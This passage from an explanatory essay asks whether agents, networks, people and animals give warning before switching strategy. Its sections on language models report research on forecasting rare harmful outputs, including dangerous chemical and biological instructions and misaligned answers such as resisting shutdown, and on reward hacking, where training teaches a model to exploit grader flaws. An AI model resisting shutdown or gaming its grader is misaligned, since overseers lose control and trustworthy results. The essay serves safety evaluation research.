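A flickering lake still differs from a softmax agent, because a lake that has turned turbid tends to stay turbid for a while. If a system leaves its usual state with probability a at each step and returns with probability b, its lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − a − b. A lake with a = 0.01 and b = 0.05 has an autocorrelation of 0.94. For the softmax agent, a is P and b is 1 − P, so the autocorrelation is zero regardless of the gap.

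The difference arises because the lake has to cross a hilltop to switch between its two states, while the softmax agent compares values directly. Over a long enough period, the ball in the two-valley landscape also divides its time between the valleys roughly by the softmax rule, with a temperature of s²/2, where s is the size of the noise. But with noise as weak as in the earlier example, crossings near the tie are too rare for an ordinary record to contain enough of them to estimate the gap.

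### What a smooth policy costs

Some agents are random by design. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus to the agent's objective equal to α times the entropy of its choice, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 for a certain choice and 0.69 for a coin toss. In the inspection example, the agent then picks its own P to maximise

6 − P × gap + α × entropy.

Raising P by a small amount lowers expected value by the gap times that amount and raises the entropy bonus by α × ln((1 − P)/P) times that amount. The two changes balance when ln((1 − P)/P) = gap/α, which is the softmax rule with α as the temperature. Xu uses the same form for agents that act repeatedly, with values that include future entropy bonuses.

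This is what restores continuity. If no reward changes by more than e, the probability that the policy gives to any action changes by at most

e/(2α(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor (Proposition 4.7). The proof has two parts. Values move by at most e/(1 − γ), much as they did without the bonus. The softmax rule then turns a movement in values into a movement in probabilities at most 1/(2α) times as large. With two options this is easy to check: the curve is steepest at the tie, where its slope is 1/(4α), and the gap can move twice as far as either value.

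A continuous policy can still change very fast. At α = 0.05, a single month's budget cut that lowers q from 0.405 to 0.395 raises the chance of a shortcut from 27% to 73%, which would look like a jump in monthly data. At α = 0.5, the same cut raises it from 47.5% to 52.5%. For far-sighted agents, the bound may not constrain the policy at all. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, it allows any change of policy once rewards move by 0.01.

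The bonus makes the agent give up some reward, P × gap per month on average. At α = 0.5 this loss never exceeds about 0.14, compared with a wage of 6. With more options the loss can be larger, up to about 7.8α per choice for a language model that picks its next word from 50,000 candidates. Xu describes the bonus as blurring such a model's output, so that flawed or invented answers keep some probability if their values are close to the best. Each lapse that serves as a warning is also a real shortcut. If a failure is so serious that even one is too many, it would be better to measure its probability before it occurs.

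### Forecasts from rare outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every candidate token and usually draws one using the softmax rule. Anyone with access to those scores can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. That probability can rise long before the answer becomes common, but it does not measure a value gap, because the scores are not the values of strategies.

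In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict failures among many more queries than they had tested. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Suppose this probability is above 10⁻⁶ for one query in 100 and above 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the queries considered become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 should then exceed 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 1.7%. In practice, they estimated this trend by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

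They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

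Another of their experiments comes closer to a strategy switch. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, multiple-choice questions with one acceptable action and one misaligned one, such as resisting a shutdown, and varied the background instructions 100,000 ways. The misaligned action becomes the model's preferred answer when its probability passes 0.5. Using only test sets in which no instruction had pushed the probability past 0.5, they forecast how often instructions would do so in a larger set. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of more than 10,000. This is a respectable result for events absent from the data, but the forecast concerns more queries of the same kind to an unchanged model, which is easier than forecasting what one agent will do as its conditions change.

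The method fails when the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In a simulated setting, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Fitting a line to the common prompts could not predict how the model would respond to the attacks. Extrapolating the value gap has the same problem with the shortcut that a colleague reveals in month twenty. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its rare failures follow the line, which reduced the squared error about sixtyfold in the simulated setting.

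When the harmful answer can take many forms, its probability is harder to compute, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling. They can use fewer samples by drawing them from a model altered to fail more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, then give each harmful answer less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. An answer made 1,000 times likelier counts as a thousandth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

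Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, extrapolate instead. They take a model before and after training on secure code, and reverse the training's effect on token probabilities until insecure code is common. Along this path, the log-odds between any two candidate tokens follow a straight line, as they do for the softmax agent when q falls. The failure rate of a whole answer need not follow a straight line, but in their tests it often came close. Each estimate used 1,024 graded answers, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. One of the misses was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Reweighting was more accurate on short expressions, but on longer programs its estimate was once nearly 80 times too low, because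 the altered model rarely made the real model's errors. The tests covered one model, Qwen3-8B, on short coding tasks.

### When the lapses disappear

The simplest way to lose the signal is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token (softmax choice at temperature zero). Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A greedy test would have missed nearly all of these requests, although anyone with access to the model's probabilities could still have read them.

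Further training can change the probabilities themselves. Reichherzer and colleagues found that 2,000 samples typically contained no insecure answer before or after the secure-code training, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had helped. Even a measured fall in P would not show that a softmax agent's preference now switches at a different point. At q = 0.5, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the rate of shortcuts from 12% to 2 in a billion, but the agent still comes to prefer the shortcut at q = 0.4.

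Training can also make a lapse the norm. In reward hacking, for example, a model earns reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the task. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of the answers that the automatic grader accepted were wrong before a short training run, and 97.8% were wrong after it. Correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2% of all answers.

Whether early lapses predict such a takeover depends on what the training rewards. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) took 14 kinds of worthless answer and multiplied the rate at which a model produced each kind by the rate at which the grader accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a model came to exploit the grader, the kind with the highest product spread first. The acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first kind in only six of the 12. But the product often failed to predict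 which kind would replace the first later in training. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the worthless answers in the model's earlier training data, since only 19 of 174,760 natural responses contained any of them.

Timing is even harder to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that a model with more reward hacking at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its answers were hacks. The order of the problems, the number of answers sampled per problem and the learning rate all affected when this happened. They fitted a simulator to ten complete runs of a smaller model, then gave it the larger model's starting rates and planned training settings. It predicted the larger model's typical time to reach that point to within about 11%.

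## Which learners and controllers slow down before they change?

An exact optimiser can switch directly to any available option, but many agents can't. A firm may raise its price slightly and keep the change if profit rises. Common training methods for neural networks adjust many numbers a little at a time, in whatever direction seems to increase the reward. Such agents, called local optimisers, improve by small steps and stay at a local best option until it disappears.

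### Small steps and late switches

Suppose an agent in the left-hand valley of the two-valley landscape, where lower is better, estimates the local slope with some random error and moves downhill by 0.1 times the estimate. The agent does not switch when the valleys become equally deep, at a tilt of h = 0, because every small step from the bottom of its valley still leads uphill. It therefore follows the delay convention and stays until its valley disappears at h = 0.385.

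Like the ball, the agent recovers from displacements more slowly as h increases. Each step removes a fraction 0.1k of any displacement, where k is the recovery rate, so the lag-1 autocorrelation of the agent's position is 1 − 0.1k. It rises from 0.80 at the tie to 0.91 at h = 0.3 and 0.98 at h = 0.38. This is a real warning of the end of the valley, but not of the earlier tie.

Small steps also produce hysteresis. If h falls again, the agent switches back only at −0.385, whereas an exact optimiser switches at h = 0 in both directions. But hysteresis alone does not prove that an agent slows down. Suppose the exact optimiser in the inspection example loses 1 unit of payoff whenever it changes strategy, and still considers only the present month. It now starts taking the shortcut when the chance of detection falls below 0.3 and returns to honest work when the chance rises above 0.5, but it gives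 no more warning than before.

Adjusting a strategy in small steps does not guarantee that an agent will slow down before it switches. The strategies between the old one and the new one must also perform worse than both, so that the agent can get stuck at the old one. When many agents influence one another, this obstacle can arise even if each agent compares its options directly.

### A game where the majority is right

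Imagine a large group in which everyone picks option A or option B and does better by matching the majority. Let p be the share that picks A, and let A be worth a(2p − 1) more than B. The difference is a when everyone picks A, zero at an even split and −a when everyone picks B. Each agent reconsiders once per unit of time on average and chooses by the softmax rule with sensitivity b, which is 1 divided by the temperature:

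P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−ab(2p − 1))).

The even split is a resting state, since P(A) is one half when p is one half. Now move a small extra share ε of the group to A. This raises ab(2p − 1) by 2abε. The softmax curve has a slope of 1/4 at the tie, so P(A) rises by abε/2. Meanwhile, agents reconsider at rate 1, which would remove the whole excess if new choices were evenly divided. The net effect is

dε/dt = −(1 − ab/2)ε.

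The recovery rate is therefore 1 − ab/2. It falls to zero at ab = 2, where the even split becomes unstable. The table also shows the size of the random fluctuations in p for a group of 1,000, calculated from the same balance between kicks and recovery as for the ball.

| ab | Recovery rate | Recovery time | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Typical fluctuation in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.6 percentage points |
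| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 5.0 percentage points |

Feedback between the agents produces this slowing, even though each agent reconsiders at the same rate throughout. At ab = 1.8, each extra percentage point of agents on A leads the next choosers to pick A 0.9 points more often, which replaces most of the excess as agents reconsider. If the value of A did not depend on what others did, the recovery rate would stay at 1.

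As ab rises past 2, the group shifts gradually towards one option, and at ab = 2.2 about three quarters of it settles there. The group can jump between options at ab = 4 if nearly everyone has settled on B and a bonus c is then slowly added to the value of A. A planner choosing for the whole group would move it to A as soon as c was positive, but the group stays on B until c reaches about 0.27a. It returns to B only when the bonus becomes a penalty of the same size. As c increases, the recovery rate falls from 0.83 with no bonus to 0.52 at c = 0.2a and zero at the threshold.

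At that threshold, B is still worth 0.44a more than A to each member, because 85% of the group is still on B. B becomes worth less than A only during the collapse, as departures reduce its value. Measuring recovery would therefore warn an observer before the collapse, but waiting for the value gap to reach zero would not.

Groups of language models behave much like this. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. In each step, one model saw a list of everyone else's opinions and stated its own, with no memory of earlier rounds. The chance of picking an opinion followed the softmax curve closely in almost all cases. One fitted parameter, equivalent to ab/2, measures the pull of the majority, and another, equivalent to c/a, measures the model's own bias. The models were not maximising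 a payoff, so these parameters describe conformity without identifying its cause.

De Marzo and colleagues then added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion. In a group of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents reversed the majority view on a question about gender, and the new majority remained after they were removed. On renewable energy, where the model's own bias was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. When the researchers gradually changed the number of stubborn agents from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back, the group flipped at different points in the two directions. The fold calculation predicted these points well on average. The researchers recorded the group's mean opinion at each setting but did not test whether its fluctuations grew or slowed before a flip.

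The size of a group might also push it towards such a threshold. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that most models' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew, and agreement is impossible once ab/2 falls below 1. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the weakening to models having more trouble recognising a slight majority in a long list, although they recognise a large one in a list of any length. However, De Marzo and colleagues found that the tendency stayed steady or strengthened slightly in three models as groups expanded from 20 to 500.

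In the mathematical model of *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026), mutual influence (coupling) above a certain limit destabilises a group's coordination. As the coupling approaches that limit, disagreements take longer to die away and their lag-1 autocorrelation approaches 1.

### When exploration changes the outcome

Learning agents often try options that look worse, in case they turn out to be better. An agent's exploration rate is how much it does this, and designers commonly change the rate during training. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2021) examines the effects of such changes when several agents learn together.

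They studied smooth Q-learning, a continuous version of a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and chooses by softmax. For two actions, the rule reduces to an equation for L, the log-odds of choosing the first:

dL/dt = β × (value of first − value of second) − αL.

Here β sets how fast the agent responds to rewards and α sets how fast it forgets. At equilibrium, L equals the difference in value divided by α/β. This is the softmax rule with temperature α/β, which is the exploration rate.

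A lone agent in the inspection example would show no critical slowing down under this rule. The values of honest work and the shortcut don't depend on the agent's past choices, so L returns to rest at rate α whether the gap is 5 or 0. The agent learns gradually, but it has only one resting state and no barrier to get stuck behind.

Two agents can get stuck in a worse equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, one of the games Leonardos and Piliouras studied, each player hunts either stag or hare. Two stag hunters get 3 each and two hare hunters get 1.5 each. If the players choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. Stag is the better choice only if the other player picks it more than 60% of the time. Leonardos and Piliouras started both players near "always stag", raised exploration and then reduced it to zero. As exploration increased, the stag equilibrium merged with an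 unstable one and vanished in a fold. The players switched to hare and stayed there after exploration had stopped, with half their original payoff.

They proved that sufficient exploration by even one player has this effect in games where both players prefer the same outcome. The less risky outcome survives. Here that is hare, because it is the better choice against someone equally likely to choose either option. In another game, where the less risky outcome is also more rewarding, the same process helps both players. If the players prefer different outcomes, the result depends on when and how much each of them explores.

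Leonardos and Piliouras followed choice probabilities through equations without noise, so they had no fluctuations to analyse and measured no warning signals. But the slowing can be inferred from their equation. If both players explore equally and α is 1, small shared disturbances to the stag equilibrium die away at the rates below.

| Exploration rate | Chance of choosing stag | Value of stag minus value of hare | Recovery rate |
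|---|---|---|---|
| 0.244 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.297 | 95% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.341 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.360 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 0.363 | 82% | 0.56 | 0 |

Just beyond the last row, the chance of choosing stag collapses from 82% to about 2%. As in the majority game, each player still ranks the old strategy higher when the equilibrium disappears. A real pair of learners with random variation in their rewards should therefore fluctuate more widely and recover more slowly before the collapse, provided exploration rises slowly enough for them to adjust.

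The same mechanism can move agents to a better outcome. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give an example with two Q-learners whose rewards are 10 and 2 if both choose their first action, 5 and 4 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The first player starts with a temperature of 1 and picks its first action 5% of the time. Raising its temperature past the fold, at about 1.51 by their equations, and then lowering it back to 1 restores every original setting but leaves that player choosing its first action 99.7% of the time.

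A reward weight can serve equally well as the control parameter. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, point out that taxing a player's payoffs has the same effect as raising the temperature, since softmax depends only on payoffs divided by temperature. In the example with the two Q-learners, taxing the first player at about 34% and later repealing the tax would have the same result as the change in temperature. They also warn that a small random change in such a parameter can push players past a nearby fold, and that restoring the parameter may not bring them back.

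### A drone that loses control

Flight experiments provide the measurements that the learning models lack. A drone's flight controller measures its motion and adjusts the rotors many times a second to hold a position or follow a path. A damaged propeller causes vibrations that disturb the sensors. The controller overcorrects, which causes more vibration. If this feedback loop becomes unstable, the rotor speeds oscillate wildly and the drone flies away.

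In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a four-rotor drone's approach to loss of control could be detected. They flew the drone with undamaged blades and with 10% or 15% damage to one propeller. It consistently lost control at around 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% during demanding manoeuvres. They analysed 247 flights of about a minute each that ended without a crash. These included hovering and path-following flights, in still air and in wind.

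They used rotor speeds because these reflect the controller's commands and act on the craft, so they capture the interaction between controller and craft that can become unstable. They subtracted a very short moving average from the speeds, which were recorded 500 times a second, then computed lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding 0.6-second window. They took the median value for each rotor in each flight.

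Autocorrelation rose slightly with damage. From a baseline near 0.5, the typical increase was 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%. Both differences are statistically clear. A randomly chosen value from flights with 10% damage is higher than one from undamaged flights 59% of the time, rising to 76% at 15% damage, where 50% would mean no difference.

The main article reports neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. It compares flights at fixed levels of damage and does not time an alarm against a later loss of control. The percentages allow a rough estimate of error rates. If the values followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to go off for 5% of undamaged values would catch about 26% of those at 15% damage and 9% of those at 10%. A single reading would therefore be weak evidence, though a practical alarm might do better, because the damaged values varied more than the undamaged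 ones and an operator could combine all four rotors over several flights.

Wind also raised autocorrelation, which made 10% damage hard to distinguish from the effect of gusts, although 15% damage remained visible. The method needs a healthy baseline and does not show how far the drone is from the threshold, but it needs no model of the drone and detected unplanned differences. Damage to the rear rotors raised autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. In a further 120 hovering flights, a similar drone with more tolerant software flew with up to 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose as damage increased.

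The limitation for strategy switches is that a drone losing control has not switched strategy. Its controller follows the same path by the same rule throughout, and fails because its corrections no longer bring the craft back. A strategy switch occurs when a delivery drone's planning software compares completing a trip with returning to base. As the battery drains, returning becomes the better plan, and the drone turns round at the point where the two are equal. A stability monitor would miss this switch, because the rotors can be in perfect order and their autocorrelation would reveal nothing about the decision. The monitor does cover the damaged drone's loss of control, but that drone can crash while "complete the trip" is still its highest-ranked plan.

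### Harvesters who compare profits

Some systems combine both processes, with individuals who choose and a population that loses stability. *Strategic control for a Boltzmann-like decision-making model* (Venegas-Pineda, Jardón-Kojakhmetov and colleagues, 2024) describes people who can use either a cheap resource that renews slowly, such as biomass, or an unlimited but expensive one, such as wind energy. Each person occasionally considers switching, and the probability that they switch is a softmax-like function of the difference in profit. Profit from the cheap resource rises with its stock, while the expensive one costs less per person when more people use it.

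That last assumption creates the feedback. Each person who leaves wind energy makes it more expensive for those who remain, so more of them leave, and the reverse happens when people return. If this effect on cost is weak, there is provably no fold, and the population's choices shift smoothly as the stock changes. If it is strong enough, there are usually two folds, and the rate at which the population recovers from a small disturbance falls to zero at each.

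For one set of values used in the paper, the simplified equations have folds at stocks of about 28.7 and 25.6. As the stock rises, the share of people using the cheap resource rises slowly to 62%, then jumps to nearly 100% when the stock reaches 28.7. Heavy use then depletes the stock, but the share stays near 98% until the stock falls to 25.6, where the share drops to about 22%. The stock then recovers, and the cycle can repeat.

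Just before that drop, the cheap resource is more profitable by 7.9 units. Just after it, the cheap resource is less profitable by 1.8 units, because so many people have moved to the alternative that its cost has fallen from 12.3 to 2.6. People rank the options differently after the switch, as in the inspection example, but the collapse causes that reversal.

Venegas-Pineda and colleagues designed ways to control these transitions but did not test early-warning signals. The zero recovery rates imply that the share of users should fluctuate more slowly and widely before each jump, if the stock changes slowly enough and the population is large enough that chance doesn't trigger the jump early. The same slowing precedes both a rush to the cheap resource and its abandonment. *Network resilience* (2020) describes this ambiguity in coupled human and environmental systems generally, where a signal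 may precede either collapse or preservation.

The choice of which quantity to track also matters. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review, reports that human responses can mute the usual signals, but that many studies have found social data much better than environmental data at predicting shifts. One possible reason comes from the harvesting model, in which the share of people using the resource loses stability, while the stock only drifts towards the level at which this happens.

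## Do people, animals and small networks show signs before changing strategy?

In the 1980s, psychologists studying how people coordinate two fingers measured critical slowing down, about twenty years before ecologists began to use it as a warning.

### Two fingers and a metronome

When people swing both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, in time with a metronome, the fingers tend to slip into a mirror-image pattern as the beat quickens. In this pattern, both fingers move inwards and then both move outwards. People who start with the mirror-image pattern keep it as the beat quickens.

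Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, set out the standard model of this switch. It treats the pair of fingers as a ball in a landscape. The ball's position φ is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, and the height of the ground is

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ.

The mirror-image pattern is the valley at φ = 0, and the parallel pattern is the valley half a cycle away, at φ = π. A faster beat lowers b relative to a. The recovery rate in the parallel valley is 4b − a. With a = 1, it falls from 3 at b = 1 to 1 at b = 0.5 and 0.2 at b = 0.3, and the valley disappears at b = 0.25. If the noise stays the same, the variance of φ at b = 0.5 is three times its value at b = 1, and at b = 0.3 it is fifteen times that value.

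Experiments confirmed this. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, list studies in which fluctuations grew around the switch and the fingers took longer to return to their pattern after a small push. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) studied people who moved between the beats and then slipped into moving on them. Fluctuations grew before the switch in both the movements and the electrical activity of the brain. Kelso's review *Multistability and metastability* (2012) reports that both effects have since been confirmed in a wide variety of systems. Theory predicted these trends, unlike most of those described below, but not when a particular person would switch.

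However, this is a different kind of change from a strategy switch. In the landscape, the mirror-image valley is deeper than the parallel one by 2a at every pace, so the two are never equally deep. An exact optimiser that always chose the deepest valley would never move its fingers in parallel. People can do so only because they follow the delay convention.

Dechaux and colleagues also tested how deliberate effort affects the signs. They analysed eight people who moved their fingers in time with a metronome as it sped up from one beat a second to three. When told to let any change happen, five people slipped from the parallel pattern into the mirror-image one at between 1.5 and 2.25 beats a second, and three never did. When told to hold on to the parallel pattern, three of the five kept it throughout and the other two kept it for longer than before. But the fingers of those who held on past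 their usual switching point fluctuated more widely than they had just before the spontaneous switch. An alarm based on the earlier fluctuations would therefore have gone off for the three people who kept the parallel pattern throughout.

In the model, effort of strength c raises the recovery rate to 4b − a + c, which postpones the switch. Faster recovery alone would not explain the wide fluctuations, so Dechaux and colleagues infer that effort also adds noise. Each person did each version only once, and everyone did them in the same order, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

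People can also change from one finger pattern to the other on purpose, which is closer to choosing between two known strategies. Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988), in *Dynamics governs switching among patterns*, found that the time such a switch takes depends on the stability of the patterns. This helps predict the course of a switch once it has begun, but not when someone will decide to make it.

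### Puzzles with a hidden shortcut

In a 2009 experiment at the University of Connecticut, 33 students looked at pictures of connected gears and predicted which way the last gear would turn if the first turned clockwise. Their first strategies were to trace the motion from gear to gear or to label the gears alternately clockwise and anticlockwise. Counting the gears is quicker, because the last gear turns the same way as the first when the number of gears is odd. Twenty-two students discovered this strategy, typically around the 20th of 32 puzzles.

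The researchers recorded each student's gaze 60 times a second. To measure how disorderly its movements were, they found stretches in which the gaze repeated an earlier sequence of movements and calculated the entropy of the stretches' lengths. The entropy is 0 if all the stretches are equally long, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, if there are three stretches, all of different lengths.

Over the six puzzles before a discovery, entropy rose and then fell, more sharply than it did before other puzzles. Each puzzle took about 19 seconds, so this gives roughly two minutes' warning. The students' speed and accuracy did not predict the discovery, nor did the number or length of their fixations (the moments when the gaze rests on one spot).

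This analysis came fairly close to forecasting. It used only earlier puzzles to estimate the chance of a discovery on the next one, and it included students who never found the shortcut. But the researchers fitted and tested their statistical model on the same students, and they did not report how often an alarm based on it would be wrong. The evidence was also modest, because a pattern this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

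The pattern also doesn't match critical slowing down very well, because the fluctuations subsided before the discovery, when they should have kept growing until it happened. The researchers think that the old way of solving the puzzles loosens first, which raises entropy, and that a new one is already forming when entropy falls.

Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, looked for similar signs in expert work. They filmed six mathematicians working at blackboards on problems from a difficult student competition, in 12 sessions totalling about four hours. One researcher noted every time a mathematician's attention moved from one piece of writing or drawing to another. A second noted every spoken sign of sudden insight, such as "aha", and found 24.

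They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ P, where P is the probability of a move given the mathematician's moves over the previous 60 seconds. A move with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3. About thirty seconds before one of her insights, a mathematician looked from a line representing an interval of numbers to a triangle on the far side of the board. The estimated probability of that move was 11%.

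Surprisal averaged 1.23 shortly before an insight and 1.07 at other times, which means a typical move had a probability of 43% instead of 48%. Surprisal began to rise more than two minutes before the insight and peaked just after it, whereas entropy in the gear puzzles peaked beforehand. When Tabatabaeian and colleagues shuffled the moves within each session 500 times, about 3% of the shuffled versions showed as large a rise before insights.

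A difference of 0.16 is too small to support an alarm without knowing how much surprisal varies from minute to minute. Insights also came about once every ten minutes, so someone who always predicted one within the next two minutes would be right up to a fifth of the time, regardless of what was on the blackboard. Times Higher Education's *Scientists show signs of 'eureka moments' before they happen* (2025) reports the researchers' caution that the signals were small and that not every shift in behaviour led to an insight.

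Tabatabaeian and colleagues model an insight as a fold. Understanding, U, runs from 0 (complete misconception) to 1 (full understanding). The pull back towards the misconception is U(1 − U), which never exceeds 0.25. Until understanding is nearly complete, the opposing drive to innovate is close to γ, the control parameter. When γ passes 0.26, the pull can no longer balance the drive, so the confused state disappears and understanding rises sharply. In simulations, surprisal rose from 0.75 to 0.86 before this sharp rise.

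The simulation shows that a fold could produce the observed rise, but other causes are possible. Tabatabaeian and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematician who is stuck may deliberately try unusual connections. In that case the unpredictable moves help bring about the insight and need not mean that anything is losing stability. The physicist Cristopher Moore told Scientific American that he would like to see the method combined with deep interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking. Such interviews might help separate these explanations.

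### Brain activity ahead of behaviour

In *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts* (2015), Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues gave 36 people a task with a second, hidden strategy. A patch of red or green squares appeared inside a frame, and people pressed a left or right button depending on which corner it was nearest. After about ten minutes, the patch's colour began to match the correct button every time, but nobody told the participants. Eleven of them started using the colour. About six noticed the match but kept using the corner, and the other 19 never noticed. Occasionally the patch appeared in the exact centre of the frame, where only colour could guide the answer, so responses to these patches showed which rule a person was following.

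Meanwhile, a scanner recorded changes in blood flow in the brain. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to tell from this activity whether a person was looking at red or green. In the eleven people who switched to using colour, the classifier could tell this from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, in the last five minutes before the switch, while they were still answering by corner. These people also answered more slowly for a while before switching, which is not the same as recovering more slowly from a disturbance. They said afterwards that they had noticed the rule at about the time they switched.

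Schuck and colleagues then tried to identify future switchers by labelling people as colour users if the classifier's accuracy for their medial prefrontal cortex was above 50%. This rule beat chance from about ten minutes before the switch, and its accuracy peaked at 73% about two and a half minutes before it. The researchers cross-validated the test by choosing the brain locations using some participants and testing the rule on others.

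Of the human studies, this one comes closest to prediction. However, only 11 of the 36 people switched, so guessing that nobody would switch is right 69% of the time. If the 73% is a simple share of all participants, the scans improved little on that guess. The main analysis also aligned the recordings to the moment each person switched, which a forecaster would not know, although a further analysis without this alignment could still tell the two groups apart. The comparison group included both people who had noticed the colour rule and people who had not, so the result does not show whether the signal reflects preparing to switch or only learning about the alternative.

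Rats show a similar order of events, with neural activity changing before behaviour. Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex precede changes in behaviour*, recorded neurons in the corresponding brain region while six rats ran laps of a maze for food. Three of the rats had to work out whether the food was on the left, on the right or on alternating sides. The rule changed without notice halfway through each session, and the rats typically changed their behaviour two laps later.

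The other three rats chose between one food pellet after one second and three pellets after a longer delay. That delay grew by a second each time a rat chose three pellets and shrank by a second each time it chose one. The rats usually favoured one option until the delay suited them, then alternated between the two, which kept the delay steady. No external cue signalled when to start alternating.

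In both tasks, the pattern of firing across the recorded neurons tended to change abruptly before the rat's behaviour did. In one session of the delay task, the firing changed around lap 26 and the rat's choices changed around lap 31. The lead must have been shorter in the other task, because the firing changed after the food rule did and the rats typically responded within two laps. In the delay task, the rats also paused at the junction and looked back and forth more often just before changing their behaviour.

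Powell and Redish found both kinds of change by analysing complete sessions afterwards. They excluded 16 sessions of the delay task in which they found no clear change in behaviour, so it is unclear how often the firing changed without a switch following. This seems to have happened in the task with changing food rules, where the firing often changed within the first 15 laps of a session without any visible change in the rat's behaviour.

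In other recordings from rats, brain activity changed with the strategy, but not clearly before it. Malagon-Vina, Ciocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Fluid network dynamics in the prefrontal cortex during multiple strategy switching*, found that firing was stable while rats followed one rule and shifted when they learnt another. *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* describes earlier experiments in which activity shifted abruptly near the point where rats adopted a new rule.

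### A network with two inputs

Researchers can see and change every internal quantity in an artificial network. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared 99 people with 99 small networks on a task much like Schuck's. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, which was often hard to see. Partway through, the colour of the dots began to indicate the correct answer.

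Löwe and colleagues counted a switch as abrupt if accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than it did for anyone in a control group whose colours never became useful. By this test, 49 people switched abruptly, on average 130 trials after colour became useful, and 46 networks did so after an average of 175 trials. Before colour became useful, the people who would later switch were no better at the hardest trials than the others (59% against 62% correct), so their accuracy did not predict the switch.

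Each network calculates

output = (motion gate × motion weight × motion) + (colour gate × colour weight × colour) + noise,

and answers left or right according to the sign. After every trial, training adjusts the weights and gates slightly to reduce the error. It also adds a small random kick to each adjustment. Finally, it pushes the gates towards zero by a fixed amount, a form of regularisation known as L1, which suppresses inputs that do not help.

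The random kicks produce differences between networks. While colour is useless, the penalty keeps the colour gate near zero, so the colour weight has almost no effect on the answers, training barely corrects it, and the kicks accumulate. With a typical size of 0.05, they would by themselves move the weight by about 0.05 × √800 = 1.4 over the 800 trials before colour becomes useful. At that point, the colour weight averaged 1.2 in networks that would later switch and 0.4 in those that would not. This difference is accumulated noise, since colour had not yet carried any information, though Löwe and colleagues call it "silent knowledge".

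Regularisation determines which networks can use their colour weight. Under the published training rule, once colour becomes useful, the colour gate grows on an average trial by roughly

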